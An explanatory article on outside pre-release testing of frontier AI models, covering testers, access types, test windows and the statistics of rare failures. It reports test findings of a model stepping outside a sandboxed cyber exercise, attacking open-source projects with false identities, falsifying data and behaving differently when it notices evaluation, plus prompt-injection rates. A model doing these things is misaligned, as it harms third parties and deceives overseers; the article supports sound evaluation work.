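# Independent testing of frontier AI models before release: time, money and timing

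## What independent testing before release is and who does it

Before releasing a new AI model, its developer (the company that trains it and decides on its release) may let outside organisations test it. This is mostly done with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Independent testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for weaknesses in the measures meant to prevent misuse. They also look for misbehaviour that no user asked for, such as falsifying data. Testers include government institutes, nonprofits and private firms. Some take money from the developer whose model they test, but they still count as independent because they are separate from the developer and reach their own findings.

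*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an evaluation as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable. The institute concedes that the science is too young for such a test to certify that a system is safe.

### Origins in 2023

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's support for outside evaluation of unreleased models to the launch of GPT-4. The team now called METR, then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and later Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023.

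These were modest exercises. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. The team also couldn't train the model further. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that a reliable judgement would require both access to the released version and the ability to train it further. The testers worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had no right to publish their findings, and there was no formal expectation that those findings would affect the release. METR has since declined to call either exercise an audit.

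Governments followed within months. The United Kingdom began building a testing team, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in 2023 within NIST, the federal standards agency. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and left its core work largely unchanged.

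### One release, step by step

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several outside tests.

A developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Outside testing begins when the developer shares a late checkpoint. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, had three days in total with what OpenAI calls a near-final, representative version of Astra. The checkpoint that a tester sees may differ from the model that customers get. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its work on earlier "proxy" models to gain time, but it considers it an unsolved question how similar a proxy must be.

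The testers then connect the checkpoint to their own test environments and begin elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. UK AISI says its staff rewrite prompts, adjust the settings that control how varied the model's answers are, train the model further on relevant tasks and look for ways around its refusals. They also build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools or queries it repeatedly. They tune these methods on separate tasks from the ones they use for scoring, so that the scores don't overstate the model's ability.

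Because a release may be close, the institute designs its experiments and drafts the format of its report before it receives the model. It runs quick automated tests first and follows up worrying results with manual work. A large jump in capability can lead to full attacks by experts, or to studies that compare people working with and without the model.

Elicitation matters because a model can fail a test either because it lacks the ability or because the tester didn't find the way to bring it out. OpenAI therefore treats all its capability results, including those from outside testers, as lower bounds. For example, Irregular, a security company, saw no successful attack by OpenAI's Astra on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave the model web access, up to 64 subordinate agents and many hours, and reported working exploits against a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system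 kernel. The two teams used different targets, so elicitation may explain only part of the difference. Still, OpenAI classed Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and a reader who had seen only Irregular's result on hardened targets might well have guessed a lower level.

Testers report their findings to the developer, sometimes including a specific problem to fix. UK AISI noticed that summaries of Astra's reasoning were often missing from the interface it was using, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyber tasks. If customers got the same interface, anyone relying on those summaries to monitor the model would miss some of its reasoning.

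The developer may then change the safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to prevent harmful use. In its account of the run-up to Astra's release, OpenAI describes a programme of internal and external attacks, followed by repairs and checks that old attacks no longer work. If a repair comes late, somebody still has to test the repaired version. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed an issue in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and that its own campaign of outside attacks confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

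The developer decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal report on safeguards informs a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the leadership then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for launch. Outside testers supply evidence but have no vote. They can warn the developer and, within the limits of their contracts, the public, but they cannot stop a release. A government can block a release, at least in part. Bloomberg reported, in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, that the US government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. The government's use of state power in that case does not imply that CAISI has a veto as a tester.

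The system card comes last. It is the developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI published Astra's on the day of release and had amended it on three dates by the end of September, once to expand on the limits of its alignment evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a set of evaluations from before deployment. An earlier Anthropic card, for Claude Opus 4.6, has separate sections on tests by three outside groups, UK AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs.

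A system card is the developer's document, and it usually only summarizes outside testers' results. Testers can sometimes publish fuller accounts, as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have done for OpenAI models after OpenAI reviewed their texts for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published require testers to get its written approval before publishing. They also class the outputs of unreleased models, and anything testers produce using those models, as OpenAI's confidential information.

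### What the testers look for

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers make it try. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Some of the flaws were previously unknown, and Irregular is disclosing them so that the makers can fix them.

A model may be able to do something dangerous but refuse to do it, so testers examine its safeguards separately from its abilities. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 prompt injections on a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, and meant to turn it against its user. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would have a success rate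 of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's own tendencies can also cause harm, without any malicious user. UK AISI built a simulation in which Astra had to solve a hard cybersecurity exercise after earlier attempts had failed. An internet connection appeared to be open by accident. Other language models simulated the responses of every tool, so no real system was at risk. Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It wrote malicious contributions and created false identities to deceive the developers.

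A rate like that is specific to the scenario tested. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and saw it falsify data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra looks close to harmless if you consider only Apollo's figures, but not if you consider UK AISI's.

### Who does the testing

The developer carries out most of the tests in a card like Astra's. The outside testers whose names come up most often have fairly distinct specialities:

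- METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own and how well it can do AI research. Anthropic cited METR's testing in support of its view that Claude Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers in that work.
- Apollo Research tests for strategic deception and sabotage.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether a model could help someone cause a biological catastrophe.
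- Irregular tests offensive cyber capability.
- UK AISI covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse, the strength of safeguards, and the behaviour of models that act on their own.
- CAISI concentrates on national security, chiefly cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks.

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline on principle, but OpenAI does not say which, so readers cannot tell from a list of testers which ones were paid. Those who decline still depend on the developer, because it chooses whom to invite and what to show them.

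Government institutes have public funding and can draw on classified information about real threats. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI also said it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

But the institutes also rely on access that developers give voluntarily. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* recounts that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first, although similar US bodies had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. The policy lasted a few weeks. On 5 October, the UK's AI minister,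 Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What each form of access lets a tester find

The most basic form of access is the ordinary API, the programming interface through which customers use a model. It is enough for checking how the finished product behaves and for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the model's refusals. It is less suited to measuring capability, because when the model refuses a question about virology, the tester does not learn whether it could have answered correctly.

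The way refusals are scored can change a test result substantially. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, well below the experts, when refusals counted as wrong answers, and 90%, above the experts, when they counted as right ones.

Testers get around this with a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The developer can also switch off the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio tested Astra's capabilities using a helpful-only version with the filters off. When asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, this version reached 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests on a helpful-only model can't show whether the safeguards work, so SecureBio also tested two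 safeguarded configurations, and the AI Security Institute also asks for the version intended for release.

Visible reasoning means access to the chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. It helps testers tell a mistake from a deliberate act. In the supply-chain simulation, UK AISI looked closely at a subset of runs where out-of-scope behaviour was more likely. Astra's reasoning addressed scope in every one of these runs, yet the model still often broke the rules. With only a record of its actions, testers could not have ruled out that it had misunderstood the task.

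A model's reasoning can also give testers cause to doubt a good result. Apollo Research found that, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being under evaluation in about half of the samples, so its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol was the natural comparison, but Apollo had no access to that model's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5 instead.

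Fine-tuning access lets a tester train the model further, to learn what a determined group could get out of it with some data and effort. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, but the work is expensive. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model itself, as an attacker might, and asked outsiders to review the method. Its reason was that few organisations beyond the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat the work. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to the reviewers' comments.

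A review of that kind depends on internal documents, such as test logs, the developer's own results and its explanation of how the safeguards work. The AI Security Institute asks for internal results to calibrate its own. If a developer's score on a similar test is much higher, the institute has probably elicited too little of the model's capability. Documents also allow an outsider to check the developer's reasoning about risk, which can't be learned by prompting the model. OpenAI's full safeguards report on Astra, which informed the decision to launch, is internal, and the system card contains only a public summary.

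## How many days testers get: the published record

Developers mostly choose for themselves whether to publish how long outside testers had with a model, and many don't. Where a figure exists, it is often a single phrase in a system card or a tester's report. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects such phrases for thirteen releases, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

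Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the collection. The author made spot checks and corrections, and tells readers who need verified information to go to the originals. At least one attribution looks wrong. The collection credits a line about Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Stein and colleagues, but the same words appear in a footnote to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Still, the author quotes the underlying documents, so readers can trace the figures.

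The rows below credited to miclchen are therefore second-hand. Those for the two newest OpenAI releases come from OpenAI's own *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and its card for GPT-6 Astra. A dash means the source gives no date.

| Model and release | Tester | First access | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | – | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
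| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | Early March | About 2.5 months before release (inferred) | miclchen |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August | 12 days | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 September | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | One week for most of the work | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | – | 7 days | miclchen |
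| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days or three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 22 September | Less than a week | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 November | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 13 November | 8 days | miclchen |
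| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | – | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January | No figure | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, limited preview 26 June 2026 | METR, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | – | No figure | OpenAI |
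| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | – | 3 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | – | "Limited", no figure | OpenAI |

These numbers are less exact than they look because they depend on whether both the first and last days are counted. SecureBio worked on GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, which is eight days if both are included. METR had o1-preview from 3 to 9 September, which is seven days by the same method, but the compilation lists it as six. The two windows therefore differ by one day rather than two.

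Weekends also affect comparisons of testing time. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, starting on a Thursday, and then three working days with Opus 4.6. If the eight days were calendar days, they included six working days, so the testing time fell by half, which is less than a direct comparison of eight with three would suggest.

The two and a half months in the GPT-4o row describe a whole programme rather than the time any one tester had. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, had access to various snapshots from early March until late June 2024, well past the release in May. GPT-4 is missing from the table because the compilation has no figure for how long outside experts had access, although OpenAI began recruiting them about seven months before launch.

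### Access, work and time before the decision

OpenAI and METR gave different lengths for the same testing of o3 and o4-mini. According to miclchen, OpenAI wrote in its system card that the work "spanned 15 days", while METR wrote that it took "only three weeks".

Both figures may be right. Three weeks contain 15 working days, so OpenAI may have counted working days and METR calendar weeks, in which case METR had access for about 21 days. Or METR may have had the models for 15 calendar days and needed most of another week for analysis and writing. It is unclear from the wording which explanation is correct.

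A reported number of testing days can refer to calendar access, the days on which the tester can query the model, or to active work, the days that staff spend on the test. The test window runs from first access to the last date on which findings can still affect the release decision. It matters most for safety, because a tester can have weeks of access and still finish too late to change anything.

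The dates are clearest for GPT-5. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August. OpenAI then had six days to act on them before it released the model on 7 August, 28 days after METR first got access. METR's "three weeks" fits the period up to the preliminary results.

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025, had preliminary findings on 14 November and, according to its list of evaluations, published its report on 19 November. METR put the length of the evaluation at two weeks, which seems to include some days after the preliminary findings. The ten days before those findings are probably a better measure of how much testing could shape the release.

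The dates for Claude Opus 4.6 are even more misleading about testing time. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint. Apollo has indicated that it tested for less time than that, and it gave no formal assessment. UK AISI also had much less than twelve days.

Some outside scrutiny of the same model came after release. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's own assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work entrusted to it. METR worked from an unredacted copy dated 11 February and a revised version received on 3 March. It published its reviews on 12 March, five weeks after customers began using the model. METR could still influence the wording of the report, and perhaps the handling of later models, but the review gave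 it no time to test Opus 4.6 before release.

A limited preview makes it unclear when the testing window ends. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, with general availability to follow within weeks. It judged the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period" and kept testing, so a finding that came too late for the preview could still affect the wider release. OpenAI gave no start date for any of the four outside evaluations in its card, so the window's length is unknown whether it ends at the preview or at general availability.

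METR's own summary for GPT-5.6 Sol has the same gap. It gives neither a start date nor a number of days, so readers can't tell whether the unstable headline result had anything to do with time. The summary does describe METR's access, which included the final checkpoint, a second version that OpenAI calls "railfree", the raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR's team had far less access to GPT-4 in 2023, when it never saw the released version.

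Testers also don't always get the version of the model that is released. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio split its eight days with GPT-5.5 between two pre-release checkpoints. When a developer changes a model late, the tester has to repeat part of the work or assume that the old results still hold.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

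In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, collected survey answers and published documents from eight developers for its AI Safety Index. One item was the longest time any outside tester had continuous access to a model before release.

| Developer | Model | Longest outside access | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | Nine |
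| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | None |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Over 5 weeks | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No figure | UK AISI, Apollo Research |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | No figure | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| Meta | Llama 4 | "Not Mentioned" | "Not Mentioned" |
| DeepSeek | R1 | "Not Mentioned" | "Not Mentioned" |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | "Not Mentioned" | "Not Mentioned" |

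These are maximums. OpenAI's answer is consistent with METR's three weeks with GPT-5, but it doesn't show how long the other eight testers had. One of the nine was Microsoft's red team, which is hard to count as independent because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen points out.

The longest testing periods are the hardest to check, because Google DeepMind and xAI, which both reported more time than OpenAI, did not name their testers. Outsiders therefore can't ask those testers whether the figures are right or how they used the time. Google also kept much of the judgement inside the company. Its testers chose their own methods and were paid for their time, but Google's staff took their raw data, rated the severity of their findings and wrote the reports. xAI said that it released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests. If so, its testers avoided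 the checkpoint problem, and their five weeks were more useful than five weeks with an early snapshot would have been.

Anthropic gave no maximum. It did describe a partial remedy for changing checkpoints. Outside testers shared summaries of their first findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them on snapshots and on the final version. This helps show whether an early finding still applies, but Anthropic, rather than an outside tester, does that check on the final version.

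Outside testing before public release can still end after a company's own staff have started using the model. OpenAI said that outside safety tests of GPT-5 ended after broad internal deployment. xAI and Z.ai said that theirs ended before broad internal deployment, although Z.ai's answer covers only tests of situational awareness, scheming and offensive cyber skills.

For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, "Not Mentioned" means only that information is missing, so people outside those companies may still have tested their models.

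### Which developers' models get outside tests

METR's list of evaluation reports gives some idea of one tester's coverage. It had 15 entries from March 2023 to September 2026, the newest on Claude Opus 5.5. METR marks twelve as partnerships with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models, and METR produced them without the companies' involvement.

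METR says it runs such independent evaluations after release. The results can inform users and governments, but they come too late for the developer to act on before release. This is a serious limitation for open-weight models, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever a later test finds.

The list has no report on any Gemini, Grok or Muse Spark model, nor on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Several other groups did test Astra before release, and UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in early October 2026, so a model's absence from the list doesn't mean it went untested. METR also says that xAI has given it access and free use of models, but this hasn't yet led to a report on a Grok model.

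The list also omits some of METR's own work, including its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Both METR and the research group Epoch AI evaluated that model before release, according to *METR*, a page in Hugo Bowne's digest of the assessment of that model. METR gave a pre-release snapshot an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6.

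The dates on the list are also poor evidence of when testing happened, because they are publication dates. METR's report on GPT-4o is dated 7 August 2024, twelve weeks after OpenAI released the model. Its report on Claude 3.7 is dated April 2025, though the model came out in February.

Outside tests can also leave out some of the models in a release. GPT-5.6 came as three models: Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The outside evaluations of capability and behaviour that OpenAI describes all concern Sol. OpenAI found that Sol's cyber capability fell short of the Critical level, and argued that the same was true of Terra and Luna because they are less capable and score lower on related internal tests.

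That is reasonable, but a smaller model isn't weaker at everything. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of practical knowledge about biological weapons, Terra scored highest of the three when refusals counted as correct, although OpenAI suspects that the test no longer separates strong models well. Sol and Terra also have new safeguards that Luna lacks, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. A good result for Sol's safeguards would therefore be little evidence that Luna's work.

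### Are the windows getting longer or shorter?

The first table lists three weeks for METR with GPT-5 in August 2025, three working days for UK AISI with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and three days for Apollo Research with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. These were different testers doing different work, in one case for a different developer, so the figures alone don't show that testing time has fallen sharply.

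It makes more sense to follow one tester and one developer. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, between 15 days and three weeks with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The time roughly tripled between September 2024 and August 2025, then fell somewhat. There is no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be the most useful one.

The increase up to GPT-5 is the best-supported change in the record. Charnock and colleagues also mention longer time frames as a recent improvement, but they cite METR and OpenAI, so this is largely the same evidence. They still concluded in January 2026 that outside testers generally get "days rather than weeks".

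UK AISI's figures for its testing time on Anthropic's models are less than a week, eight days and three working days. All three fall within about four months, too short a period to show a trend. Anthropic then gave the institute no time with Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September 2026. Given the White House requests that Politico reported that month, this may have more to do with American policy than with a tight schedule. CAISI had a week with both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

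Voluntary disclosure biases the published testing windows, but the direction is hard to guess. Testers who had little time have a reason to say so, because it qualifies their results, and this would make the published windows shorter than usual. Apollo, for example, gave its short window with Astra as one reason why low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence either way. Developers that gave testers plenty of time also have a reason to mention it, which would bias the published windows towards longer ones.

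I therefore would not claim an industry-wide trend in either direction, but the record supports a rough range. Named testers whose windows have a definite length got between three days and three weeks, less than the 20 business days that are appropriate for most methods under the EU's code of practice. If METR kept access to GPT-5 until release day, its total time with the model might have reached 20 business days, but miclchen could not establish whether METR kept access that long. The unnamed testers at Google and xAI may have had longer.

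### Many models or deep tests

The number of models a group tests is a poor guide to how much testing it does. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, lists a pre-release evaluation and risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR also measured the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Of these five models, only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max received a full risk assessment before release. A risk assessment goes further than a capability evaluation because the tester also has to judge whether the model's abilities are dangerous in practice, which usually requires information from the developer.

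METR has since put more effort into work that isn't tied to a single release. In the same report it announced plans to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals. In March 2026 it published an account of how one staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. METR's *Updates* also lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Each exercise lasted about as long as METR had with GPT-5, its longest documented window for a single model.

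The speed of access matters as well as the number of days. Apollo had three days with Astra, with high-throughput access and a visible chain of thought for two of them. It tested the model in six environments. OpenAI reports 10,000 ordinary runs of one scenario and another 20,000 in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. Few testers could have done that much testing in three days with an ordinary customer's query limits.

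Still, running one scenario 30,000 times mainly provides evidence about that scenario. Testers have to think of the next one, build it, and read enough of the results to see whether the model understood its task. UK AISI built the simulated supply-chain attack as a new evaluation for Astra, but it could not complete its tests of how well monitors catch the model when it acts as an agent, and more queries per minute would not necessarily have let it finish them.

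Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access may be enough to test a minor update, but that a large jump in capability calls for more. By that reasoning, a short test of Claude Opus 5 could be defensible, because Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already in general use. Apollo's three days with Astra are harder to defend, because OpenAI had just rated that model Critical in cybersecurity, and deception by a model with those skills could do much more damage.

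## What a test window of a given length can show

Whether three days is enough depends on how rare the failure is and how many times the tester can run the model in that time. Elementary probability relates the two. The calculation gives an upper limit on what a test that finds no failures can show, because real tests break its assumptions, usually in ways that weaken the evidence.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

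Suppose a model fails with probability p each time a tester runs it on a certain kind of task, and no run influences another. A single run goes well with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model fails once in 1,000 runs on average, a tester who runs it 1,000 times has only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

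*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to public sets of harmful prompts, which testers use to check whether a model refuses. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times has a 73.1% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Testers need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance below 5%, but the largest of the eight sets compared has 2,100. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 100 times, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

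The tester doesn't know p but can put an upper bound on it after n runs without a failure. The usual bound is the failure rate at which n clean runs would have only a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is known as the "rule of three".

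The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out a complication rate much above 3%, but not one of 2%. The approximation works for samples larger than about 30.

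The bound is also easy to misuse, because it is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, not the most likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later decisions as a precaution may make those decisions worse. It recommends combining the data with other knowledge about the event. For an AI model, the obvious starting point is its predecessor's record, but this can be badly misleading. In Apollo Research's simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data about 200 times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

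What a clean result shows also depends on whether anyone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. The same applies to software that grades a model's behaviour. If it catches only half of the failures, the true upper bound on the failure rate is about twice what the rule of three gives.

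### A worked example

The run counts here are illustrative and don't come from any real test. Suppose a tester runs 20 copies of a model in parallel, day and night, and each run takes four hours. Each copy completes six runs a day, so the tester gets 120 runs a day. That gives 360 runs in three days, the length of Apollo's window with Astra; 960 in eight days, the length of SecureBio's with GPT-5.5; and 3,360 in 28 days, the time between METR's first access to GPT-5 and the model's release.

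If the tester spends every run on one risk and sees no failures, the upper bounds are 0.83%, 0.31% and 0.09%. But testers usually examine several risks. Dividing the eight-day total among five risks leaves 192 runs for each, and the bound rises to 1.6%. If the tester also needs two days to connect the model and get the test software working, 144 runs remain for each risk and the bound is 2.1%.

| Window | Runs on a single risk | Upper bound | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Runs per risk, with five risks and two days of setup | Upper bound | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
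|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 360 | 0.83% | 30% | 24 | 12% | 2% |
| 8 days | 960 | 0.31% | 62% | 144 | 2.1% | 13% |
| 28 days | 3,360 | 0.09% | 97% | 624 | 0.48% | 46% |

Setup takes two days however long the window is, so it uses up two-thirds of a three-day window but only 7% of a 28-day one. Extending a window from three days to eight therefore allows six times as many useful runs, though the window is less than three times as long. This is a good reason to prepare as much as possible before access begins.

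Even the best bound in the table, 0.09%, is compatible with almost 900 failures per million runs in ordinary use. That rate might be acceptable if the failures are clumsy answers, but not if they are working instructions for a weapon.

The number of days matters less when runs are short. Apollo managed 10,000 ordinary runs of one scenario in its three days with Astra, and saw 17 cases of falsified data. If it had seen none, it could have put an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate. A tester with the 360 runs of the example would have had a 54% chance of seeing no cases, so Apollo probably found this behaviour only because it had high-throughput access.

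### Small numbers of attempts

Long, difficult tasks allow far fewer repetitions. For example, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

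The natural estimate of the success rate is 30%, but the standard exact method for small samples gives a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. An attacker would need many tries to have a good chance of success at the low end of that range, while the model would succeed more often than not at the high end.

If the true success rate is 30%, a tester with time for only three attempts would see three failures about a third of the time. That tester might well have reported that no model could yet complete the exercise. People testing by hand often make even fewer attempts. The AI Security Institute says its expert red-teamers usually try each scenario only once. If the model does not fail on a single attempt, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 95%, so the result gives almost no information about how often it would fail.

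Small samples are much better at showing that something is possible than at measuring how often it happens. One completed attack shows that the model can do it, so the result for Mythos Preview was important despite the wide interval around its success rate.

Partial scores also help, because a pass-or-fail score treats every unfinished attempt alike. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI noted that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that the model is not penalised for setting off security alerts. The result therefore concerns small, poorly defended networks and does not show how the model would do against good defences.

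### More tokens for each attempt

Each attempt on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could complete the exercise with fewer than 30 million. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no successes, however many days were available.

The institute also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task it can complete with a given reliability, measured in human working time. For one recent model, the 80% horizon on the institute's cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from about two hours to 14.

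The reason seems to be that longer tasks need more tokens. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. A failure may mean that the model lacked the ability or that it ran out of tokens.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint exercise with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. It notes that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a danger threshold. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so steady gains require exponentially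 more computing.

Extra tokens help much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the budgets that published tests typically use with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, also gained only 0.3 points, but its usual budget was already 16 million tokens.

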